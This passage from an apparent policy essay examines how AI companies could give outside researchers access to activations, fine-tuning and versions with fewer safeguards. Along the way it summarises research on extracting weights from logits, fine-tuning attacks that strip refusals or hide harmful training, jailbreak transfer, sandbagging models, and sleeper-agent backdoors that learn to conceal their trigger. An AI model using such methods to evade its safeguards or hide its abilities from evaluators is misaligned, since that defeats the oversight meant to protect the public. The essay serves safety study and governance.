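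Anthropic takes the threat from insiders much more seriously in its recommendations for automated AI research, a threshold it said in November 2026 it had met. It wants developers to show that even malicious insiders with the most access, up to the chief executive, would gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to log all critical AI development and to use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour. Such controls would make a research visit more cumbersome, but they would also weaken the security case against allowing one, because a company that can contain a malicious chief executive should be able to contain a malicious visitor with far fewer privileges.

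### Reading a model without holding it

Much research on a model's internals doesn't require a copy of the weights. Under what Charnock and colleagues call structured access, the company provides a tool that lets a researcher choose the prompts and the layer to study, then returns activations or gradients.

None of the three frameworks sets terms for outsiders who want to read activations or gradients. Google and OpenAI promise to secure interfaces to unreleased parameters, but activations are computed from the parameters and are not parameters themselves. Whether activations should get the same protection depends on how many of the parameters someone could work out from the output of the tool used to read them.

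Carlini and colleagues investigated part of this question in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They exploited the last step of the computation, in which a model multiplies a list of activations, *h*, by a matrix of weights, *W*, to produce a logit for every word fragment in its vocabulary:

logits = *W* × *h*

The vocabulary is much larger than the list *h*. If *h* has 2,000 entries, the logits can vary in at most 2,000 independent directions, even when there are 50,000 logits. An attacker who collects the logits for enough prompts can count those directions and learn the length of *h*, which is the model's width. The same calculation recovers *W*, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

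Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their public interfaces to hinder the attack.

Those models are now obsolete, but the algebra applies to any model with the same kind of last layer. A researcher who received complete logits through a special tool could skip the hardest part of the attack, reconstructing them from the limited data in the public interface. She would learn something about the model's design, which a company may consider a trade secret, but she could not run the model with only its last layer.

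Raw activations from every stage of the computation could reveal much more. Most of a model's weights are in matrices that turn one list of numbers into another. Anyone who sees enough exact inputs and outputs of a matrix can solve for its entries. If the input lists have 10,000 numbers each, about 10,000 independent examples are enough. Gradients allow a similar calculation because they pass backwards through the same matrices. Rounding errors and missing stages would make this harder in practice. Carlini and colleagues worked only from outputs and did not attempt it. Still, a tool that returned every intermediate value without limit could come close to revealing the weights.

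A cap on output deals with most of this danger. A matrix with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million entries, so a thief would need to extract roughly that many numbers to copy it, and a large model has hundreds of such matrices. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data also rely on this size. OpenAI already rate-limits and monitors interface access to parameters.

Companies also have to guard against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's written answers. This transfers some of the existing model's abilities without access to its weights. xAI, another company in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, protects against large-scale extraction of its models' reasoning because rivals can use that text to reproduce advanced abilities at far lower cost. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a post from 30 September 2026 about disrupting "a coordinated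 model-distillation campaign". On this evidence, a large collection of raw chains of thought may be more useful to a rival than a small sample of activations.

### A visitor who sees only summaries

Suppose a visitor wants to test whether Astra's activations can be used to detect lies that can't be detected from its answers. She gives OpenAI 2,000 test conversations, half of them set up so that Astra lies. OpenAI's tool trains a simple classifier on the activations and returns one score per conversation, without showing her the activations themselves. Those 2,000 scores are far too little data to reconstruct even one of Astra's weight matrices, and she cannot run Astra elsewhere, fine-tune it or remove its safeguards.

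OpenAI already does something similar internally. It monitors internal work with classifiers that read activations, like the one that guards Astra's public version, and on 7 August 2026 it extended this monitoring to all internal use of Astra with tools. OpenAI has therefore shown that it can turn activations into scores on a large scale, though it would still have to build an interface for visiting researchers.

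With unlimited prompts to test against OpenAI's own detectors, the visitor might find wording that escapes them, so OpenAI could cap her queries or train a separate classifier for her experiment. Her experiment would also need a place in the secure environment that OpenAI now requires for Astra, and in August many of the company's own projects were still waiting to move there. OpenAI might reasonably delay or restrict the visit for these reasons, but it could not plausibly claim that 2,000 scores would help her steal the weights.

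With only summaries, the visitor can test for patterns she already suspects, but she can't browse the activations for unexpected ones. She also has to trust that OpenAI studied the right model and reported the scores correctly. A small sample of raw activations from a few layers would let her explore further and check some of the scores herself, without giving her anything close to a copy of the model.

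### Publishing weights above a threshold

Google's framework lets it relax security when the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. This clause applies to both misuse and AI research, and it waives only the security condition. Google must still find the remaining risk of an external release acceptable and support that judgement with a safety case.

A safety case for publishing model weights could hardly rely on refusals or monitoring, because anyone can remove the safeguards from published weights. It would need another basis, such as evidence that similarly capable models were already public with few protections. Google does not explain which benefits would count in favour of publication, so researchers can't tell how much their own work would count.

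OpenAI has no comparable clause. It treats the release of weights as a change that may require a new assessment. If staff plan to publish the weights, OpenAI expects them to include fine-tuning in their tests, since attackers could fine-tune the model too. It did this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published in August 2025. Staff trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach High. This sets a precedent only for models below the threshold. To publish the weights of a High model, OpenAI would have to reconcile publication with its rule that access must be strictly limited, and the framework has no guidance on how to do that.

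Anthropic came close to ruling out open release for models that needed ASL-3 protections. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it warned that passing the required red-teaming might be "difficult or impossible" if it released the weights, because fine-tuning would probably make the safeguards easy to remove. Its current table of thresholds has no exception for open release.

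### Open-weight models as substitutes

Researchers who can't inspect Astra's internals can download an open-weight model instead. They can read every activation, compute gradients, alter the weights and publish what they find without asking the developer. Other researchers can repeat the work on the same model years later, whereas a company can update or retire a closed model at any time.

This kind of research can show that something is possible. For example, Arditi and colleagues found that a small edit could disable refusals in many models, which gives every developer a reason to protect its weights. Researchers can also hide an ability in an open model and check whether a new method finds it. If the method misses an ability they know is there, a company has little reason to trust it on a model whose abilities are unknown.

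Attacks that researchers develop on open models sometimes work on closed ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used gradients from open models to find strings of characters that made those models comply with harmful requests. Adding the strings to requests for closed models succeeded 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude 2. Both models are long out of date, and today's classifier guards would change the numbers, but the gap between the two models shows why results from an open model can't replace a test of the closed one.

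Anyone with an account could run that test, because a jailbreak needs only a prompt. Findings about a model's internals are harder to check. If researchers discover a pattern of activations that accompanies lying in an open model, they need OpenAI's help to look for it in Astra. They can't assume it will be there, since the two models had different training and may represent the same idea differently. They also couldn't learn from an open model why Astra's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour than its predecessor's did.

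The difference in ability between open and closed models matters most near the thresholds. By studying a model that cannot break into a hardened system, researchers cannot learn what happens inside a model that can, or whether the stronger model would hide that ability during a test. An open model at the same capability level would be a much better substitute. Its release would also weaken the case for guarding the closed model so tightly, because anyone seeking the dangerous capability could download the open model.

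## Fine-tuning by outsiders

Researchers can retrain an open-weight model however they like. A company can also let outsiders retrain a closed model without giving them a copy, through a hosted fine-tuning service. The customer uploads a file of examples, and the company trains a private version of the model on its own servers. The customer can then prompt it much like the standard one.

Fine-tuning a model through the company's service gives an outside researcher more influence over it than ordinary use does. A prompt affects one conversation, whereas training changes the weights and can alter how the model answers questions very unlike her examples. But she has much less control than someone who holds the weights, because she can't copy the model or run it elsewhere. The company can also inspect her examples, test the new version before she uses it, screen her prompts and the model's answers,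 and shut the version down.

### How the training works

The simplest method is the subject of OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. Each example pairs a prompt, *x*, with the answer the customer wants, *y*. Training adjusts the weights, *θ*, to reduce a measure of error called the loss:

loss(*θ*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. The loss is about 4.6 when *p* is 1% and about 0.7 when *p* is 50%. The service lowers the loss step by step using gradients, as in the model's original training.

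OpenAI has offered two other methods. In direct preference optimisation, the customer supplies a good and a bad answer to each prompt. In reinforcement fine-tuning, which works only with reasoning models, the customer supplies a way to grade the model's answers, and training reinforces the chains of thought that led to high grades.

All of these let the customer choose the data while the company controls the procedure. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, and call access white-box only if researchers can also write their own loss function. These researchers could, for example, add a penalty for a pattern of activations that accompanies lying, then see whether the model still lies.

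### What the frameworks say

Of the three current frameworks, only OpenAI's mentions fine-tuning access. It applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't cover. One example is a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning, if the change makes earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". A new fine-tuning service therefore requires a new assessment only if someone judges that the earlier reports no longer apply, and the Safety Advisory Group settles ambiguous cases.

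Trust-based access allows different fine-tuning rules for different users, so OpenAI could let vetted researchers fine-tune a High model while denying this to the public. According to a footnote, versions OpenAI fine-tunes from a model below High will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. Models at High have no such exemption, and OpenAI doesn't say whether each customer's training job would need its own assessment or one assessment could cover the whole service.

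Anthropic addressed the question more directly in its old policy than in its new one. In a footnote to version 2.2, it doubted whether a model could pass red-teaming if its weights were published or if "untrusted users" had "unmoderated fine-tuning access". That doubt did not extend to fine-tuning that Anthropic moderated, or to fine-tuning by people it trusted. Anthropic evidently expected to sell fine-tuning, because it left a margin in its capability assessments in case someone used one of its "own finetuning products" to push a model over a threshold.

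Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted account of how the company met the deployment half of the standard, gives fine-tuning as an example of new access that could make safeguards harder to enforce. Before Anthropic offers such access, its Responsible Scaling Officer must consider several factors, including whether the company could still provide classifier guards, monitoring and a quick response to jailbreaks. The report doesn't require any particular result, so the officer could approve or refuse the access.

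Version 3.4 has no clause on fine-tuning by customers. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic warns about "unauthorized access to or modification of models", which would hardly describe fine-tuning that the company had approved. Anthropic's broader promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections and report noteworthy changes to them would still apply.

Google's framework doesn't mention fine-tuning by customers either. Its security rules are meant to prevent unauthorised modification of the weights, so they don't prohibit a training job that a customer orders and Google runs. But such a job could weaken the safeguards as much as an unauthorised modification could.

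Google's deployment rules fit fine-tuning by outsiders better. Google treats versions that stem mainly from the same foundational training run as one model, and it counts any release to people outside the company as an external deployment. A version trained for a customer seems to meet both descriptions. However, Google reassesses a new version if it has gained enough capability to undermine the earlier judgement that its risks were acceptable. Fine-tuning that made the model stop refusing requests without making it more capable could avoid reassessment. To prevent this, Google would have to account for customers' fine-tuning when it first assessed the safeguards. The framework lets staff do so by considering how likely it is that someone will circumvent or deactivate the safeguards.

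### Which models outsiders can train

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service, and on 2 July it excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Researchers can therefore use the service only if their organisation is already an active customer. These customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, according to a company notice that a customer quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

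She would also be limited to old models. In April 2026 OpenAI listed three versions of GPT-4.1 for supervised fine-tuning and a 2024 version of GPT-4o for training on images. These models came out before July 2025, when OpenAI first treated a model as High. A reply in another forum thread, *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), confirmed that the documentation listed no GPT-5 models for fine-tuning. The reply also said that OpenAI was not removing fine-tuning itself, but about two weeks later the company announced that it would.

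Some customers have been able to train a model above a threshold through Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud. In May 2026 Microsoft listed the original GPT-5 for reinforcement fine-tuning in private preview, open only to selected customers. OpenAI had treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology at its release in August 2025. Independent researchers have no right to join a private preview. Microsoft has also kept older models open for longer, with plans to offer training on GPT-4o until at least September 2026 and to keep the resulting models running until March 2027.

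Earlier fine-tuning offers for Claude and Gemini covered models below the thresholds. In 2024, Amazon let cloud customers fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that predates ASL-3. In 2025, Google let cloud customers fine-tune some Gemini 2.5 models, which it had not found to have reached a CCL.

OpenAI's closure should not be read as a consequence of its Preparedness Framework. The notice, as the customer quoted it, gave no reason, and the customer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. The closure also covers models below High, for which the framework requires very little, and the framework would permit fine-tuning of a High model under sufficient safeguards.

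### How training weakens safeguards

When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it said it would screen customers' training data with its moderation tool and a filter based on GPT-4. Qi, Zeng and colleagues soon undid the model's safety training by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20 (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2023). In a test of 330 harmful requests, the share that the model answered harmfully rose from 1.8% to 88.8%.

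A filter should catch ten plainly harmful examples, but it is less help with ordinary data, which the same study found also weakened the safeguards. After training on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 31.8% of the requests, up from 5.5% in a comparable baseline. A customer who trains on such data has done nothing wrong, and inspecting her file would reveal nothing suspicious.

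A malicious customer can also hide what she is teaching the model. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi, Wei and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4 on examples that each looked innocuous. The model then acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time, and the attack evaded inspection of the data, safety tests on the trained model, and classifiers on its inputs and outputs.

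These models are old, and companies have since improved their classifiers. The customer's training doesn't change the classifiers, so they still screen a model that has lost its refusals. But companies have mostly tested them against people who write prompts. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an early version of its classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four answered all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. None of the participants could retrain the model. Someone who can may be able to teach it to disguise its answers, as Halawi and colleagues did, so the company would need to repeat the test with attackers who can retrain the model.

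Training can also change a model in ways nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

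Outsiders used a commercial fine-tuning service to show that training GPT-4o, a closed model, on a narrow set of examples can damage its behaviour broadly. This is evidence of danger for a company deciding whether to offer fine-tuning, and it is also a discovery about how models generalise. The outsiders repeated the work on open models, but without the service they could not have shown that the effect occurs in GPT-4o.

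### How training reveals hidden abilities

Developers already use fine-tuning to measure danger, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required at least some basic fine-tuning in capability assessments, partly to minimise refusals. If a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately performs worse on a test than it could, OpenAI plans to find a testing method that overcomes this or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

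Fine-tuning is a promising way to find out what a model can do, because a model that already has an ability needs little training to show it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on models trained to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability without the password. Training on one locked skill could also unlock others.

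In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues made the test harder by dividing researchers into two teams. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose under certain conditions, and the other tried to identify them. The second team could not pick out the sandbagging models by reading their answers, because these models imitated weaker ones convincingly. Methods based on activations did better but were still unreliable. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbagging models' full performance every time. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

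That false alarm matters less to someone assessing how dangerous a model could become, because an attacker with the same access could obtain the ability whether training uncovers it or helps to create it. A company assessing whether its model is deceptive needs further evidence, such as whether the improvement came unusually quickly.

Fine-tuning can also test whether a safeguard has removed dangerous knowledge or only suppressed it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined open models whose developers had tried to make them forget such knowledge. They could undo the best of these unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. The success of attacks that altered a model also helped predict the success of new attacks that used only prompts, though it tended to give an overestimate. Fine-tuning can therefore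 give a cautious estimate of how well prompt attacks might work, even on a product that customers can't fine-tune.

This method might also narrow the gap between Astra's two biology scores, which differed only in how staff counted refusals and incomplete answers. An evaluator could train a copy of Astra to answer harmless laboratory questions in full, then give it the test again.

### A researcher with harmless data

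Suppose a university researcher suspects that a High model gives deliberately weak answers whenever a prompt resembles a safety test. She wants to train it on 3,000 ordinary questions about cooking and travel, paired with good answers, and see whether the behavior persists. Many businesses fine-tune models on similarly ordinary data, so they could learn from the result whether their own models might retain a flaw they don't know about.

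Her experiment has a precedent. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. But those researchers planted the behaviour themselves, whereas she wants to study one that may have arisen by accident in a commercial product.

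Her data is harmless, but fine-tuning on harmless data weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. OpenAI would still need to know whether its safeguards report covers a version trained this way. If not, it would have to measure how many refusals the training removes and how well the classifiers handle the answers that get through. If it relied on trust-based access, it would also need to know who she is. OpenAI has not published a standard for judging this information for a Critical model.

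If an outside researcher asked to fine-tune an ASL-3 model from Anthropic, the main question would be whether the classifier guards and monitoring would work as well on her version as on the public one. Her request is easier to approve because she doesn't need an exemption from the guards. Google would need to know whether the training had added any abilities. If the model had reached a misuse CCL, Google's governance body would also have to accept the remaining risk, and it could count in her favour that only one person would use her version.

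All three companies could get most of this information by training the model and running their usual refusal tests before giving her access. They could reduce the risk further by running only a fixed list of, say, 500 test prompts, returning the answers and then deleting the trained version. Even a model with no refusals left can do little harm if it answers only 500 prompts the company has already read.

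The company would also have to tell her exactly what it did. Companies commonly mix safety examples into a customer's training data so that the model keeps refusing. Those examples might remove the habit she is studying, and she would wrongly attribute the change to the cooking questions. She would also need the same 500 answers from the model before fine-tuning, and assurance that the company had not updated it in between.

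Even then, she could misread a negative result. Hubinger and colleagues found that training their models against prompts that set off the bad behaviour could teach them to recognise the real trigger more precisely and hide the behaviour the rest of the time. If the weak answers disappeared from her 500 prompts, the habit might be gone, or it might now appear only on tests that looked more realistic. To find out, she would need a second batch of prompts, written after seeing the first results, so the company would have to keep her version of the model until she finished.

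## Versions with fewer safeguards for vetted users

Many outsiders only want the existing model to stop refusing their requests and don't want to retrain it. A request for a working exploit reads much the same whether it comes from a hospital or a criminal, so a company that judges by the text alone must refuse both or help both. Under trusted access, the company also checks who the user is, what the work is for and whether it can monitor the account before relaxing some safeguards for that user. The same information can justify tighter safeguards. OpenAI, for example, makes Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher-risk.

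Trusted access is safe only if the vetting and monitoring protect about as well as the safeguards they replace. The expected harm from one request is roughly a product of four factors:

expected harm = *m* × *h* × *u* × *d*

Here *m* is the chance that the request is malicious, *h* is the chance that the model helps, *u* is the chance that nobody stops the attack in time, and *d* is the damage it would do. Relaxing a safeguard raises *h*. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of exploit requests under standard safeguards and 92% in a Daybreak Blue setting, about 38 times as many. If one public request in 100 is malicious and *u* and *d* stay the same, the expected harm per request is higher for vetted users when more than about one in 3,800 of their requests is malicious. The true increase in *h* is probably smaller, because attackers who are refused will try other wording. Monitoring can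 also offset some of the increase by lowering *u*.

Vetting usually also covers how applicants log in and who else can use their computers, because identity checks don't help if a thief takes over an approved account.

### What each framework allows

Anthropic has promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections, which include exemptions from classifier guards for trusted users. This commits it to having some system of exemptions but doesn't entitle anyone to an exemption.

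Anthropic's most detailed exemption scheme is for cybersecurity, which has no separate threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic instead assessed the cyber risk of its model Mythos 5.1 under its Frontier Compliance Framework and placed the model in the lower risk category. Security researchers will therefore learn little from the Responsible Scaling Policy about what Anthropic owes them.

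OpenAI counts trust-based access itself as a safeguard, but gives it as an example only for High models. Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, so when OpenAI relaxes Astra's safeguards for approved customers, it is extending that idea to a Critical model.

Google treats a small private release as less risky and may skip a full capability assessment for a few trusted testers. But Google doesn't promise them a version with fewer refusals or explain in its framework how someone becomes a trusted tester. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, publish rules for applicants.

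### Programmes for security work

OpenAI's programme began as a limited pilot. In April 2026, TestingCatalog reported that the company was expanding it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In August, OpenAI divided it into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. At the time, many defenders were facing high refusal rates from several companies' models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

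Blue reduces refusals on some general-purpose models for defensive work, such as analysing malware. Red also covers exploit development and penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Red members can use the specialist model GPT-5.6 Cyber and can apply separately for access to GPT-6 Cyber.

On 1 September, OpenAI said that advanced cyber work with Astra would go first to a small group of alpha testers and then to Daybreak Blue. It did not explain how it would choose the testers. At the launch two days later, OpenAI planned to introduce looser safeguards through Daybreak "in the coming weeks". In November, OpenAI still listed reduced refusals on Astra for Red members only and said it was working on extending them. The 92% completion rate therefore came from a setting that OpenAI had tested but Blue members did not have. Four later general-purpose models,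 including GPT-6.2 Astra, also had reduced refusals only under Red.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable to look for flaws in software, but Anthropic redirects requests for exploits or penetration testing to one of its Opus models. Mythos is only for vetted users. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the restricted line began with Project Glasswing, which had about 50 partners in April 2026, and Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations by June. Mythos 5.1 was initially open only to US organisations, and Anthropic was coordinating with the US government to admit others.

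Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October. All three include recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and the cyber safeguards depend on the tier.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work covered | Main checks | Size and review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and adults on paid plans | Sorting reported flaws, malware analysis, checking patches | Identity check and physical security key for individuals; review of capabilities and planned work for organisations | No figures in OpenAI's guide |
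| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development, vulnerability research | Separate approval and stronger verification | No figures in OpenAI's guide |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Identity or business check; extra login security | No default limit on users; two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | Proof of testing work; background checks; organisation-controlled devices | 75 users; two weeks, with delays |
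| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Attack testing of critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government | 25 users; no target |

Anthropic requires approved users to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, and by default its staff may review conversations that automated checks flag. Customers already exempt from retention can stay exempt for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing a system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which customers store the data in cloud infrastructure they control and normally do the human review themselves.

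Joining OpenAI's Daybreak does not give a customer zero data retention. To use GPT-6 Cyber in a project that already has zero retention, the customer must set up Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI is testing as a way to monitor safety while preserving customers' privacy.

Approved members still face restrictions. OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off until an administrator or user turns them on, and members may not use them to serve customers. Anthropic requires a separate application for each service that a member offers to clients. It can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

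Neither guide reports how many applicants the company rejects or how many approved users it catches misusing the model. Without those numbers, outsiders can't estimate *m* or *u*, so they can't tell whether the vetting makes up for the weaker safeguards.

### Programmes for biology

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open to organisations whose research purpose fits their institutional mission. Approved uses can include vaccine development, public-health work, supervised teaching and biosecurity. Applicants confirm that they have ways to report misconduct, controls against insider threats, and a named person who oversees access. They must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours. Most must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over use that broke the terms.

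OpenAI has a separate model for the life sciences, GPT-Rosalind. Organisations with business or enterprise agreements can request it, and labs at US universities can apply through an academic plan, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. OpenAI also offers a less restricted version of its services to select institutions with service agreements, through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

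Anthropic directs professional biology work to its Opus models instead of its public Fable models. Approved scientists can use Mythos 5.1 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, with safeguards designed for professional research, while the safeguards in other fields stay on. Anthropic enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government and planned to admit more. It judged that Mythos 5.1 did not reach the next threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy and kept the protections it had used for Mythos 5.

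### Whether safety research is an eligible purpose

None of these programmes lists measuring a model's dangerous abilities, or studying when it refuses, as an accepted purpose. Daybreak is for defending computer systems. Anthropic admits "individual researchers" to Defense Access, but it describes only security work there, such as confirming flaws in software. OpenAI's biology terms come closest, since they allow "biosafety, biosecurity, and responsible-research activities". A researcher could argue that measuring how much a model helps with weapons is biosecurity.

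The rules don't exclude safety research by name either, but one of them would interfere with it. Anthropic prohibits "any request with stated malicious intent" in every tier of its cyber programme. Researchers who study refusals write such requests to test whether the model helps someone who admits to planning a crime. A member who ran that test would break the programme's rules, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which still applies to approved users, lets the company limit or suspend an account on suspicion of a violation.

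Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed safety testing, separately from trusted users, as a reason to apply different safeguards. But the company's application system is designed for professionals who need restricted capabilities for their work. An outsider who wants to test the model itself has to present the work as something else or hope that Anthropic selects her as an evaluator.

Research grants rarely fill the gap. Any researcher can apply to Anthropic's AI for Science programme for up to $50,000 in credits per project, but Anthropic kept biologists and chemists on its Opus models when it announced this. It also tells applicants that it can't give them models the public doesn't have, because it needs to keep a free, high-volume scheme sustainable. The credits can still help a researcher who wants to send a public model 50,000 prompts.

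Anthropic made an exception for research on rare diseases. Successful applicants received credits, and Anthropic said projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions". Applications closed on 2 August 2026. The company can evidently attach an exemption to a grant when it values the purpose, and it could do the same for safety research.

OpenAI keeps its academic offers apart. A university lab in its ChatGPT for Academic Researchers programme must still apply separately for GPT-Rosalind.

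### A hospital's security engineer

Suppose a hospital's security engineer learns of a flaw in the software that stores patient records. She needs to know whether an attacker could exploit it, because fixing it would take the records offline for a night.

Anthropic's Defense Access covers this kind of check. An administrator has to apply on behalf of the whole hospital, provide its business registration number, describe the security work and confirm that staff log in with more than a password. From 15 December 2026, the login method must also resist phishing. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The hospital may object to the data retention if the engineer's prompts contain patient records, but she could avoid this by testing a copy of the software that contains only invented patient records.

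If she needs a working exploit, she would need Red Team Access. The hospital would then have to name a testing team and its lead, prove that it has a security programme, and show the team's certificates, published work or a past test report. As an operator of critical infrastructure, it would also have to provide its listing in a sector registry. Many hospitals have no testing team. Anthropic expects them to hire a testing firm, which then applies instead.

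At OpenAI she has a similar choice. Daybreak Blue helps sort reported flaws, but SiliconANGLE reported at launch that it does not support determining whether a newly discovered flaw can be exploited. For that the hospital needs Daybreak Red or one of the security companies listed in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), such as IBM, CrowdStrike or NCC Group. With a partner company, the partner uses the model and reports what it finds, and the hospital never gets direct access. That suits the engineer well enough, since she wants an answer about her records system rather than the model.

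### A university researcher

Suppose a university researcher wants to measure how well Astra and Mythos write exploits, and asks for versions with the refusals removed. She sets up deliberately vulnerable software on her own machines, so she meets the condition that members attack only systems they own or have permission to test. But she has trouble meeting almost all the other conditions.

A researcher who applies alone can get OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, which leaves Astra's safeguards unchanged, or Anthropic's Defense Access, which includes Mythos but not exploit development. Higher tiers are for organisations. Anthropic lets universities apply as organisations, but it reserves Red Team Access for testing firms and in-house teams whose core work is offensive security. OpenAI describes Daybreak Red as open to "approved business and enterprise organizations". A university with its own red team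 might qualify, but a professor with two doctoral students probably wouldn't.

Approval for a higher tier would only partly help her. OpenAI says that Daybreak does not remove all refusals, and Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may still block permitted work. Refusals would make her results less precise, as they did in Astra's biology test. If Mythos completed 40 of 100 tasks and refused 25, it might be capable of anywhere from 40 to 65, even if it performed as well as it could on every task it accepted. The 40 would still be a useful estimate of what an approved user, or someone who stole that user's account, could easily obtain.

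She would also struggle to compare the two models. Each company relaxes a different set of safeguards and may adjust them during her study. If Mythos completed more tasks than Astra, it might be more skilled or it might refuse less often. Another laboratory repeating the experiment would first need its own approval.

If the researcher were interested in biological weapons instead, Anthropic's cyber programme would not help her, because it leaves the biology safeguards in place. OpenAI's biology programme might accept her university if someone there had the authority to sign and could oversee her access. But the terms cover "legitimate, beneficial" biology, and OpenAI would have to decide whether a long list of questions about making pathogens qualifies. OpenAI did supply a version of Astra without refusal training to SecureBio, an evaluator it had chosen. That is the kind of model she wants,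 but she can't apply for it through either company's programmes.

### Narrow eligibility and established institutions

Under an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company might turn away an organisation whose main business is outside defence or whose identity it cannot confirm. Anthropic also considers whether someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. It is more cautious if the organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, who might use the capability for other purposes.

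These reasons make sense for a model that can write exploits. A short list of permitted purposes also makes monitoring easier. If the hospital has permission to test its records system and its account starts attacking a bank, the company can see that something is wrong. If a researcher wants to try every dangerous request she can think of, the company would have trouble telling her activity from that of a thief using her account. The public benefit of her work is also harder to predict than that of an engineer who fixes a vulnerability in a hospital's systems.

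But a researcher can provide a baseline by agreeing on a fixed list of prompts in advance, as she might for a fine-tuning experiment. The company can then investigate any other request. Exploratory work would remain difficult, since she can't list prompts she hasn't thought of yet. The need to monitor users therefore justifies restricting how she works, but not leaving her purpose off the form.

Many of the conditions favour established institutions. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or membership of an international association of security teams. An in-house team can qualify with a bug bounty programme that has run for at least 12 months. OpenAI's biology schemes often start from an existing service agreement, and its academic plan for GPT-Rosalind covers only US universities. New groups and researchers in poorer countries will find it harder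 to produce the right documents, even if their work is good.

Both companies have taken steps to address this for defenders. Anthropic accepts smaller testing firms that have been registered for a year and employ two certified testers, and individuals can join both companies' lower tiers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* reported that OpenAI committed $1 billion to an initiative that gives priority to defenders with few resources, including local governments, community banks and open-source projects. Some of that support combines access with training and technical help.

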